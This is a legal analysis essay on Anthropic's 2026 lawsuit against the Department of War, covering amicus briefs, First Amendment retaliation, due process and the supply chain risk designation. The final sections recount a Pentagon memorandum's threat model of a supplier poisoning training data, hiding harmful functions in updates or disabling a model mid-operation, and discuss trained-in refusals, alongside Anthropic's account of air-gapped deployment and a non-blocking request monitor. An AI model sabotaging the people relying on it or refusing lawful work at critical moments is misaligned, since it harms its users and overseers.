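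**AI researchers.** Thirty-seven employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief within hours of Anthropic's complaint. *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026) lists Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, among them. The employees argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI and discourage experts from openly discussing the technology's risks. Lin cited the second argument several times as evidence that the measures suppressed speech and harmed the public.

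The signatories spoke for themselves, not their employers. Many of them worked for OpenAI, which benefited directly from the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. That makes their support more persuasive than a customer's would be. Google's position was more mixed, because it competes with Anthropic but is also listed as an affiliate in Anthropic's disclosure to the court.

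**Microsoft** builds Claude into products that it sells to the military, so it had its own money at stake. Microsoft (2026) asked Lin to block the designation temporarily for existing contracts. Its main complaint was that the Pentagon had given itself six months to replace Claude but had given its contractors no transition period. Microsoft said that contractors would immediately have to search their products for Anthropic's technology, rebuild some of them and check that the new versions still met their contracts. It warned that this could hamper American troops "at a critical point in time."

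Microsoft also wanted to give the two sides time to negotiate, and thought they already agreed on much. It said that AI should not conduct mass surveillance within the United States or be able to start a war on its own, and that it believed the government accepted this. Microsoft was less pessimistic than Anthropic about reaching a settlement, perhaps because it did not want to choose between a major customer and a major partner.

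TechNet and three other technology trade associations filed a joint brief (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). They took no position on Anthropic's restrictions and agreed that the Pentagon could buy on whatever terms it liked. But they said companies spend heavily on security clearances and certifications because they expect the government to follow its own purchasing rules. If an agency could turn a contract dispute into a security designation, they argued, some companies would decide that government work was not worth the risk.

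The associations also said that programmers use Claude to write code that ends up in many other products, and that a company often cannot tell afterwards which parts Claude wrote. They did not know whether the Pentagon would reject such products, or whether a cloud company with military contracts could still offer Claude to civilian customers. Hamilton's answers at the hearing settled some of this, but not until almost four weeks after Hegseth's post.

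ACT | The App Association, which represents small developers, raised similar questions about free, publicly shared code that Claude might have helped write. It said small firms were especially vulnerable to sudden changes in government rules.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* reports that 22 former high-ranking military officials supported Anthropic. They told Lin that the measures would "materially detract from military readiness and operational safety." Their statement was useful to Anthropic because the government's whole case rested on national security, where judges usually defer to it.

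In Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026), a separate group of former national security officials argued that Lin owed the government no deference here because its security rationale was a pretext for retaliation. They said the government had decided on the punishment before taking any of the steps the law requires. They also invoked the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person without a trial. Lin did not discuss that argument. Courts have mostly applied the ban to legislatures, so extending it to a president's order would have been a bold step.

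The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a joint brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other organizations. In *Anthropic v. Department of War*, their lawyers, Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026), argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's choices about how to design its models. On that theory, demanding a model without certain limits could raise a free speech problem even if the company had never publicly criticized the Pentagon. Lin did not need to adopt that theory, because she based her First Amendment finding on Anthropic's public statements.

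## Was Anthropic punished for what it said in public?

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for their speech. Lin accepted in March that the government could hold its own views on AI in warfare and choose suppliers who shared them. But she found that it had probably punished Anthropic for taking the dispute public, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation."

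Retaliation cases turn on motive. An agency may cancel a contract for many reasons, but the same cancellation can be unlawful if officials meant it as payback for criticism. Officials seldom admit to that, so judges look for it in steps. Following earlier appeals court rulings, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California asked whether Anthropic was likely to prove three things:

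1. It had engaged in speech that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial motivating factor in the response.

If so, the burden shifts to the government, which must show it would have done the same thing without the speech. This last step comes from a 1977 Supreme Court case about a teacher who lost his job after calling a radio station about a school memo, and who had also made obscene gestures at students. The Court held that the school board could win by proving it would have let him go anyway. The rule is meant to keep people from being punished for speech without shielding them from consequences they would have faced regardless.

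### Anthropic's speech

Amodei had argued publicly for limits on government use of AI before the talks broke down. In a January 2026 essay, he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism." The passages Lin quoted are about governments in general. In his 26 February statement about the Pentagon's demand, he wrote that in some cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values."

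Anthropic easily met this part of the test. Courts give their strongest protection to speech on matters of public concern, and whether the military should let AI kill people without human oversight is clearly such a matter. The Pentagon had also been arguing its side in the press. In early February, Michael complained to reporters about a company that sells AI to the department and then won't let it do "Department of War things."

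The government did not contest the second step. Lin also cited a brief from investors who choose companies partly for their values. The investors said the measures would silence the kind of corporate speech they rely on to make those choices.

She quoted the general rule from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court case. The gun-rights group claimed that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views, and the justices unanimously let the claim go ahead. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic also worked through third parties, though he announced it openly.

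### The officials' own words

The parties mostly disputed the third step, for which Anthropic had unusually direct evidence. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs." Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI safety among its main causes. He wrote that Anthropic's stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and that its relationship with the government had "therefore been permanently altered," and he promised to replace Claude with a "more patriotic service."

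Trump and Hegseth also accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the posts repeatedly mentioned rhetoric and ideology and nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that the private talks had been "cordial and amicable." Her reading is plausible, but the posts also support reading the accusation as a complaint about the contract. In the same sentence as "strong-arm," Trump accused Anthropic of forcing the military to obey its terms of service, and Hegseth wrote that the company's true aim was a veto over operations.

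The Pentagon's internal papers are harder to read that way. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. He accused it of exploiting the negotiations for its own public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." He listed this among the reasons Anthropic had gone from a manageable business problem to an "unacceptable national security threat." He wrote the memorandum before the government had a lawsuit to answer, so his complaint about the press is good evidence of what officials had in mind.

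Michael wrote that the risk first rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose again when it claimed a say in operations. He listed its conduct in the press third, followed by a report that someone at Anthropic had questioned how the military used Claude during an operation. Lin described the press conduct as the principal reason, which is stronger than the memorandum's wording supports. But Anthropic only had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, not the main one, to shift the burden to the government.

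### Is refusing a contract term speech?

The government said in a 17 March filing that Trump had acted only when Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions, "which refusal is conduct, not protected speech," according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. On this account, Anthropic's opinions were not the reason. The company had warned about the dangers of AI for years while officials bought Claude, cleared it for secret work and expanded its use. Then the Pentagon asked for a term it considered essential, and Anthropic said no. Officials did not want to call the company "for permission to shoot down enemy drone swarms."

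The worry behind this argument is sensible. Contractors often refuse terms, and if a refusal became protected speech whenever the contractor issued a press release, any commercial dispute with the government could become a constitutional one.

Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, made a similar argument before the ruling, although he had no sympathy for the government's behavior. In *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026), he imagined a company that sells the National Park Service humane traps for relocating wolves and coyotes, under a contract that forbids any other use. The service asks for the right to make "any lawful use" of the traps, and the company suspects that the service wants to kill the animals to please ranchers. The company refuses, and the government penalizes it.

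Dorf thought the government in this story had obviously retaliated, but for what the company did rather than what it said. People who refuse something on principle usually do so because of their views, and they often explain those views, but he argued that this does not make the refusal speech. He pointed out that religious employers who objected to covering contraception in their health plans relied chiefly on a religious freedom statute, not on the right to free speech.

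One of his two exceptions was that officials might also have wanted to punish Anthropic for things it had said. He thought the "woke" and "virtue-signaling" remarks were close to an admission of this.

Lin reasoned similarly. She held that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech when it publicly explained the impasse and its reasons. She did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects a position that a company takes in private contract talks. Even if the government was right that a refusal is conduct, it could therefore still lose if it had punished Anthropic for the public explanation.

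Dorf's other exception was that a language model, unlike a trap, is in a sense made of expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. If training Claude is comparable, the government might violate the First Amendment just by punishing Anthropic for refusing to supply a version without the two restrictions. Anthropic did not argue this, though the civil liberties groups that supported it made a related point about model design. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, a guest post on Dorf's blog, Özden (2026) noted that both sides in *303 Creative* had agreed in advance that the websites were expressive, so the Court never said how to tell whether a product is expressive. The Pentagon could also object that it wanted Anthropic to drop a contract clause,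 which would not necessarily require retraining the model.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The government's other argument was about cause. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, its lawyers wrote, none of this would have happened.

That is probably true, but Lin held that the government instead had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had turned down the terms without saying anything in public. Under the precedent she followed, it was not enough to show that it *could* have done so. Suppose a builder refuses to lower his price for a city contract and also criticizes the mayor on television, and the city then bans him from all its work. He might well have avoided the ban by lowering his price, but that doesn't show that the city would have banned him if he had refused quietly.

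She gave two main reasons for thinking it had not shown this. First, Claude Gov had carried the same usage restrictions since the Pentagon started using it in March 2025, and nobody had suggested that they made Anthropic untrustworthy. Second, the measures went far beyond what a failed negotiation called for. If the Pentagon only feared that Anthropic would interfere with military operations, she wrote, it would presumably have "just stopped using Claude." Instead, the measures applied permanently to every federal agency and also reached the private business of every military contractor.

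The history of the restrictions shows that officials did not see the two limits as a sign of a saboteur, which badly undermines the claim that they feared Anthropic. It is still weaker evidence than it looks, because it does not show that they would have accepted a refusal to remove the limits. Hegseth had changed the policy on 9 January, and a customer can tolerate a clause for eleven months and then decide that it must be removed.

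Anthropic's long record of public advocacy is just as ambiguous. The government cited it as evidence that officials could tolerate the company's opinions. But general warnings about AI are easier to tolerate than a chief executive publicly rejecting the Pentagon's terms during a negotiation, so officials' tolerance of the warnings is weak evidence of how they would react to the criticism.

The timing doesn't settle the matter either. Lin wrote that the government adopted its measures only when Anthropic publicly discussed the dispute, but that was also when Anthropic finally refused. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the refusal and the criticism, so the government's measures the next day could have been a response to either. A company that had refused without criticizing the government publicly would make a useful comparison, but by Michael's account the other suppliers had all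 agreed.

The best evidence for the government comes from the meeting on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, when Hegseth privately threatened most of what he and Trump later did. His one condition was that Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic's own witness did not report any demand that the company keep quiet. This suggests that the result might have been the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin recounted the threat elsewhere in her opinion but did not discuss it in her analysis of cause.

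Anthropic could point out that officials often make threats in a negotiation that they do not carry out, and that Michael was still trying to close a deal on 4 March. The dispute had also been in the news for more than a week when Hegseth made the threat. Michael dated the company's "hostile manner through the press" to the final weeks of the talks, so publicity may have helped provoke the threat.

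None of this proves what the government would have done if Anthropic had said nothing, but the government had the burden of proof on that point and had not offered evidence that would settle it. Lin's conclusion is therefore easier to defend than her confidence that the speech was the main reason the government acted. She made the finding of retaliation final in August, in the *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026).

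The breadth of the measures is strong evidence that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, because banning the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude does nothing for military operations. But they might have wanted to punish the refusal itself, perhaps as a lesson to other suppliers. The official's remark in February about making Anthropic "pay a price" supports this reading. Lin also needed the posts and Michael's memorandum to connect the punishment to Anthropic's speech.

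Excessive measures can be unlawful whatever the motive. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted in the March blog post *Anthropic vs. DoW #5*, thought the government could refuse to buy Claude but could not impose a blanket designation, because that would override the detailed rules of procurement law. The more the government insisted that it was responding to a contract refusal, the harder it became to explain why it had used a law about sabotage.

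In a June filing, the government again denied retaliating unlawfully but acknowledged that agencies had moved to drop Anthropic's products after the company resisted the government's demands, according to The Daily Record's *Trump administration denies unlawful retaliation in Anthropic AI blacklisting* (2026).

### The unions' case

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the government in a retaliation case on 26 February, the day Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. Lin has to follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings. The case began in March 2025, when Trump used a national security power to end collective bargaining at many agencies. Six unions representing about 800,000 federal workers said he was punishing them for suing and criticizing his administration, and a district judge blocked the order.

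The unions could also point to hostile language, in a White House fact sheet released with the order. It said that some unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda" and that he liked working with unions "who work with him." In *Am. Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit assumed that the unions could meet the first three steps of the test but ruled for the government on the last. It concluded that Trump would have issued the order anyway, because the order itself contained nothing retaliatory and the fact sheet, read as a whole, showed a concern that union rules made it harder to manage agencies with security work.

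Lin explained in a footnote why the case was different. The union order was neutral on its face and had a "legitimate grounding in national security concerns," while the hostile remarks were isolated lines in a separate sheet of talking points. In Anthropic's case, she wrote, the measures themselves were openly retaliatory, and the government had given no legitimate security reason for such broad prohibitions.

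The first distinction works well for the two posts, which contain both insults and orders. It works less well for the formal designation, because Hegseth's letter under Section 3252 used dry statutory language, much like the union order, and the remarks about the press were in a supporting memorandum by Michael. But that memorandum was closer to the decision than a White House fact sheet. It was part of the file on which Hegseth acted, and it listed Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason for the designation.

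Her second distinction is more open to challenge. The unions had also argued that the order's odd coverage revealed its motive. It covered agencies with little apparent security role, and it spared many police officers and firefighters but not the prison staff whom the lead union represented. The Ninth Circuit replied that an order could cover too much or too little without being retaliatory, and that judges need not adopt the "most jaundiced" explanation. Lin relied heavily on excessive breadth, so this passage was a problem for her. But Congress had expressly given the president the power to exclude agencies from collective bargaining, whereas neither of the posts about Anthropic cited any such power.

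In June the appeals court reissued its opinion as *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026) and removed the sentence about covering too much or too little. It gave no reason and still thought the unions were reading too much into the order's coverage. The change leaves the government with a somewhat weaker precedent on breadth. Judge John Owens had also warned in a separate opinion that a ruling on a preliminary injunction may offer little guidance once the court has a full record. His warning applies equally to Lin's March ruling.

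### National security and the courts

Judges usually defer to the government on national security because officials know more about threats than courts do. Lin acknowledged this but relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court said that security concerns do not "warrant abdication of the judicial role." Judges still have to decide for themselves what the First Amendment means.

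The government won that case. The Supreme Court let Congress ban training and expert advice for terrorist groups, even when the help consisted entirely of speech, and it deferred to the government's view that such help was dangerous. In the unions' case, the Ninth Circuit cited the decision as a reason to give the president the benefit of the doubt. The precedent therefore supports Lin on the power of courts to review such decisions, but it is little help in deciding how skeptical they should be.

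The judge compared the danger that officials described with the measures they took, and found that the two didn't match well. She did not decide the most sensitive military questions, including whether Claude was safe for autonomous weapons and whether the Pentagon was right to want unrestricted use. Making this comparison requires no military expertise for the ban across civilian agencies. It requires some for the designation, because a judge has to decide how far a supplier's possible interference could spread through national security systems.

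At the hearing, the government's lawyer also suggested that Lin use the more lenient *Pickering* test, which courts apply to speech by public employees and contractors, but she held that he had raised it too late.

### How commentators received the ruling

Michael wrote on X that the ruling would upend the president's role as commander in chief and disrupt Hegseth's ability to conduct operations "with the partners it chooses." This does not address the ruling's reasoning about speech, and Lin had left the Pentagon free to choose its partners. PJ Media's *Judge Lin Blocks Pentagon AI Decision and Extends Lawfare Pattern* (2026) made a similar mistake in saying that agencies "must now continue working with" Anthropic. The Daily Wire's *Is A Leftist Judge Taking Risks With America’s Military?* repeated the administration's argument that a vendor had tried to tell the commander in chief how to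 fight a war. It mentioned the retaliation finding but gave no argument against it.

Other conservative writers sided with Anthropic. *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, suggested that the kind of name-calling that pleases Trump's supporters would probably hurt the government in court because it exposed an ideological motive.

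Andrew McCarthy, a senior fellow at the National Review Institute, welcomed the injunction in National Review's *Court Grants Anthropic Injunction Against Trump Admin’s ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*. He agreed that the case was about unlawful punishment and not about who should set the terms for military AI, but he explained the punishment differently from Lin. What really bothered the administration, he wrote, was the idea that anyone other than Trump "gets to decide anything," and it had tried to put Anthropic out of business when the company "didn't back down." In April, he wrote in National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* that the administration had punished Anthropic both for resisting the government's demands and for publicizing its objections.

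McCarthy meant this as a condemnation, but it supports the First Amendment claim less than Lin's account does. If the administration could not tolerate being refused, it might have done the same to a company that refused in private.

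## Was Anthropic owed notice and a hearing?

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take a person's liberty or property "without due process of law," and companies count as persons. Anthropic argued that Trump and Hegseth had shut it out of government work and labeled it a danger to the country without first telling it the charges or letting it answer them. Lin found in March that Anthropic would probably win on this claim too. Unlike the retaliation claim, this one did not depend on motive, so even officials who sincerely feared sabotage would have had to let Anthropic respond.

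The government's obvious objection was that nobody has a right to a government contract. Courts accept this, but they protect a company's freedom to compete for work without officials secretly ruling it out as dishonest or dangerous.

### A milk supplier and a nursing company

Old Dominion Dairy Products was a small family firm that depended almost entirely on selling milk to American military bases overseas. In March 1979 it was bidding for a new contract on Okinawa when an Air Force analyst accused it of overcharging under the old one. The accusation rested on contract terms whose meaning was seriously disputed. The contracting officer read her report on 21 March and decided that the firm lacked integrity. Over the next five days, officials spoke to the company repeatedly without mentioning this decision. They then gave the contract to a Japanese competitor whose price was about $1.4 million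 higher. An officer in Yokohama, who had received the same report, rejected Old Dominion's low bid there as well.

In *Old Dominion Dairy Products, Inc. v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), Judge Edwards wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the officers who denied Old Dominion two contracts had a reasonable basis for their decisions but still violated the Constitution. By calling the company dishonest, the government had effectively barred it from nearly all government work. Officials therefore had to tell it the charges as soon as possible and let it respond before they acted, even though it had no right to either contract. Edwards did not require a formal hearing. Officials could have sent the company the report behind the charges and listened to its answer in whatever time remained.

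Harm to reputation alone does not trigger these protections. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against a man whose photograph the police had put on a flyer of "active shoplifters," because the flyer had harmed only his reputation. In *Trifax Corp. v. District of Columbia* (2003), Judge Tatel called the resulting test "reputation plus," which requires that the government harm a company's reputation and also tangibly change the company's position. A formal ban on bidding for contracts meets the test, as does "broad preclusion," in which an accusation is so damaging that the company can hardly get work in its field.

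Trifax, which supplied nurses to public agencies in Washington, failed this test. The city's inspector general had published a report accusing it of underpaying staff and overcharging the city, without first letting the company comment. But the city never formally barred Trifax, which won some contracts and lost others afterwards. One of the agencies in the report hired it again.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

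The government told Lin that Anthropic still had private customers and so had not suffered a "complete prohibition of the right to engage in a calling," a phrase from a 1999 Ninth Circuit decision. Lin answered that a company can be deprived of liberty even if it keeps some of its business. Trump's order permanently banned Anthropic from federal work, with no procedure before or after it. Lin also found that the measures broadly precluded Anthropic from pursuing its business, because they threatened billions of dollars in government work and would have cut it off from any company that wanted to do business with the Pentagon.

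The formal ban is the better ground. Anthropic was rapidly adding large private customers that spring, so it is hard to argue that it could barely work in its field, though Hegseth's ban might have had that effect if the Pentagon had enforced it. A promise never to "do business with them again" clearly excluded the company from federal contracts. The D.C. Circuit has said that formally barring someone from just "some category" of future government contracts is enough, so even the narrow Section 3252 designation would qualify.

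Lin did little to answer the 1999 decision. Her court has to follow the Ninth Circuit, but she relied mainly on the D.C. Circuit's test. In her August ruling, she cited a more recent Ninth Circuit decision that recognizes a claim when official stigma comes with a tangible loss (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She based the finding on Anthropic's lost right to be considered for contracts and left broad preclusion undecided.

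Two D.C. Circuit rulings that month on the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies" showed how much the choice of argument can matter. The drone maker DJI argued only that the label broadly precluded it from its trade, and the court rejected its due process claim on 14 August, as McNabb reported in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (2026). Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, argued that its listing automatically disqualified it from certain contracts, and won four days later. Judge Garcia wrote in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the company did not have to name a contract it wanted, because the disqualification itself was the injury.

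### The risk of a mistake

Once a company has a legally protected interest, a judge has to decide how much procedure the company should get. Lin used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. The judge weighs what the company could lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake under the existing procedure, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and how much they would burden the government.

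Lin thought both sides had a lot at stake, because the case involved Anthropic's reputation and eligibility for federal work as well as the government's interest in national security. The result therefore depended on whether notice would have helped prevent a mistake and whether the Pentagon had time to give it.

Anthropic had some warning. Hegseth threatened the designation to Amodei in person on 24 February. But he told Anthropic what he would do if it refused his terms, not that he suspected it of being a potential saboteur. The designation letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal but didn't include the facts behind the decision, which the company learned only through its lawsuit.

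Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that nobody had raised the fear of disruption during the negotiations, according to the blog post *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. Those talks continued until 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Pentagon officials, like the officers who kept telephoning Old Dominion, could easily have mentioned the accusation but didn't.

In his memorandum, Michael assumed that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it down on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic said that, given a chance to respond, it could have explained that it had no way to do either. The government did not dispute this evidence, and its audit of the software was still under way three weeks after the designation. Imposing the penalty before finishing the audit created an obvious risk of error.

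Notice would also have let Anthropic respond to Michael's other complaints. He wrote that Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but he was referring to an unnamed executive's comment to a software vendor, and he did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use. Anthropic could have answered the allegation that it demanded an approval role by citing its proposed contract clause, which disclaimed "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making," according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*.

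Michael ran the negotiations, so he presumably already knew about that clause, but Hegseth, who made the decision, may not have. A reply from Anthropic would have been especially useful because Michael, who assessed the risk, had spent three months bargaining against the company.

A reply from Anthropic might still have changed nothing, since Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before Michael's memorandum existed. But the D.C. Circuit has been reluctant to excuse officials for failing to give notice because a reply would have made no difference. In Hesai's case, the government argued that the lack of notice was harmless because the company had not shown what evidence it would have submitted. Garcia rejected the argument, relying on earlier decisions in which the court had refused to assume that a reply would have been useless.

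### Was there an emergency?

The government can sometimes act before giving notice and a hearing, such as when a warning could defeat the purpose of acting. Lin gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's assets, because a warning would let the group move the money. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without notice, partly because someone could have sailed it away or hidden it.

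The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's terms would limit its ability to fight and that the company's growing hostility in the talks suggested it might tamper with Claude. Lin found no evidence of an emergency "whatsoever." The Pentagon had done business on the same terms for more than a year, she wrote (slightly less for Claude Gov), and it planned to take six months to remove Claude. Nothing in the record showed that the danger had increased by 27 February or 3 March, apart from the deadline Hegseth himself had set.

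The six-month transition is strong evidence but doesn't settle the question by itself, because a military that depends on a tool may have to keep using it for a while, especially in wartime, even if it has good reason to distrust the maker. But the Pentagon could have sent Anthropic the four-page memorandum on 3 March, waited 30 days for a reply and still removed Claude by the end of August. It could have stopped placing new orders in the meantime.

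Notice would not have tipped off a saboteur either, because Hegseth had threatened the designation a week before he signed it. Garcia made a similar point about Hesai. The Pentagon said advance notice might prompt companies to hide their ties to foreign governments, but Hesai already knew it was under scrutiny because the Pentagon had put it on the list once before.

Officials had even less reason to hurry the wider measures. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that Claude posed any risk at civilian agencies or in the private business of military contractors, let alone an urgent one.

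### Later appeals and a silent statute

The government also argued that Anthropic could challenge the designation afterwards. Lin replied that a later appeal is enough only if officials have a strong reason not to give notice first, and she had found none. The two posts provided no way to appeal.

The Pentagon tried a similar defense against Old Dominion. After the company sued, the Pentagon formally suspended it, then argued that the suspension procedure gave the company a chance to respond. Edwards answered that the company had lost the contracts before the suspension began, and that the Pentagon had never given it a hearing. He noted that the court had previously allowed suspensions of up to a month without a chance to respond. That lets officials act quickly while they investigate, but Hegseth's designation was immediate and permanent.

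Finally, the government argued that Section 3252 does not require advance notice and sometimes lets officials withhold information, so the Pentagon satisfied due process by following the statute. Lin held that complying with a statute does not excuse officials from following the Constitution. She also saw no sign that a need for secrecy had prevented officials from warning Anthropic. The government had filed its evidence on the public docket, except for one report that it asked to seal to protect a vendor's business interests.

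Lin left Section 3252 itself intact. She expected that officials could often use it lawfully without notice, for example in a real emergency, against a foreign actor without due process rights, or against a hostile party that did not rely much on federal contracts. Anthropic was an American company with a large federal business, and the Pentagon had shown no emergency.

The exception for foreign actors may be narrower than it sounds. Hesai is a Chinese company, and the law behind the Pentagon's list did not expressly require notice either. The D.C. Circuit still held that the Pentagon had to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before finalizing the designation. The court took this rule from its 2001 decision about groups that the State Department had labeled terrorist organizations.

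Lin relied on Hesai's case when she made her due process finding final on 27 August. In September, a different D.C. Circuit panel rejected Anthropic's challenge to the designation under Section 4713, which has its own exception for urgent cases, and found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

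Winning on due process alone would not have protected Anthropic for long. Old Dominion won its appeal but did not get its contracts back, because the court could not know whether a warning would have saved them. Hesai's victory gave the Pentagon another chance to follow the right procedure. If lack of notice had been the only problem with Anthropic's designation, Hegseth could have sent the company the memorandum, considered its reply and designated it again.

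## Did the Pentagon have the legal power to designate Anthropic?

Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had misused Section 3252. This was a more serious challenge than the lack of notice, because Hegseth could not fix the designation by repeating the process more carefully if Anthropic did not meet Congress's definition of a supply chain risk.

Anthropic brought this claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which tells courts to set aside an agency's decision if officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them, skipped a required step, or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, which roughly means without a reasoned basis in the evidence. Lin found in March that Anthropic would probably win on all three grounds. The Pentagon's defense relied almost entirely on Emil Michael's four-page memorandum.

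### The Michael memorandum

Michael began by writing that AI models are opaque and "acutely vulnerable to manipulation," according to the March opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A malicious supplier could "subtly poison the training data" by planting examples that later make the model misbehave in situations the supplier chooses. The supplier could also hide a harmful function in an update. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations," and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party."

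Any AI supplier could poison its training data, so Michael needed a reason to single out Anthropic. He cited the company's conduct during the negotiations: its strict terms, its claim to an "approval role" in operations, its hostility in the press, and its questions about a military use of Claude that he said the existing contract clearly allowed.

The Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer attached the memorandum to a joint recommendation, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The two officials added that Anthropic had the "potential" to subvert Claude because the model needed continual updates. Lin noted that they did not explain why this made Anthropic riskier than any other company that regularly updates its software.

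Two weeks later, the government also told Lin that Anthropic's foreign employees were a security risk. It accepted that rival AI companies employ foreigners too, but said the "consistently responsible and trustworthy behavior" of those companies' leaders reduced the risk. Like the memorandum, this argument depended on whether officials trusted Anthropic's management. Lin did not discuss it in her opinion.

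### The "approval role" and the question about a raid

Michael did not say in the memorandum when Anthropic had asked for an approval role. In a sworn declaration on 24 March, the day of the hearing, he traced the claim to the 4 December conversation about real-time exceptions to the two restrictions. He took Anthropic to be demanding a veto that it might use when a delay could lead to American deaths.

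*Anthropic vs. DoW #5* pointed out that the government's 17 March brief left out the hypersonic missile attack Michael had publicly used to illustrate the problem. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the two restrictions, which it had suggested it might waive in particular cases.

A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call to a software company, which is a reason to reject the contract rather than to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The restrictions were promises by the Pentagon. If it broke one, Anthropic could complain or sue but could not stop the model from working.

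Michael had a better argument about limits that Anthropic might train into Claude. He said on a podcast in early March that he did not want the defense contractor Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model that had a "policy bias" from Anthropic's "constitution," its culture and its people, Semafor reported. (The constitution is a document describing the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.) Training does shape what a model will help with, and a refusal at the wrong moment could be dangerous even if nobody intended harm. But the Pentagon could test for such refusals and choose another model if it found them. They would be an openly acknowledged defect in the product, which is quite different from sabotage.

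The incident during a military operation was also less dramatic than the memorandum suggested. It consisted of the unnamed executive's comment to a software vendor. According to *Anthropic vs. DoW #5*, the government's brief described a call to Palantir about Claude's use in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its August ruling that the evidence did not settle whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that the operation was legal or moral. The court added that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use, and the government did not dispute this. A military planner might still worry about a supplier that asks such questions, but mainly because the questions could lead to a contract dispute.

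### Could Anthropic reach a model on a classified system?

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful answers. After that, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it or cut off a customer at any time. The company has much less control once it gives someone else a copy to run.

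For the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and the contractor runs it on a cloud system that may be "air-gapped," meaning disconnected from outside networks. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, swore that the company then has "no ability to access, alter, or shut down the deployed model." Anthropic also cannot see what military users type into Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

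Ramasamy compared the model to a cake in a restaurant. Once the waiter has served it, the chef cannot reach into the dining room and change the recipe. If the cake is missing even a teaspoon of baking soda, the kitchen has to bake another one.

To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new version and deliver it as a complete replacement, whereas other software companies can often send out a small patch. The cloud company and the Pentagon test the replacement before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its responses with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The Pentagon tested new versions extensively before deploying them in June and November 2025, and the government did not dispute this.

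Michael also warned about "drift," the risk that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. AI developers use the word for more than one problem. A model can become less reliable because the world changes while the model doesn't, as when an enemy introduces a weapon that did not exist during training. A developer can also retrain a model and accidentally make it worse at something it used to do well. Ramasamy answered that an installed copy of Claude does not change or degrade by itself. The Pentagon could therefore end up with an outdated model or a worse replacement, but Anthropic could not alter the installed copy by feeding it new data.

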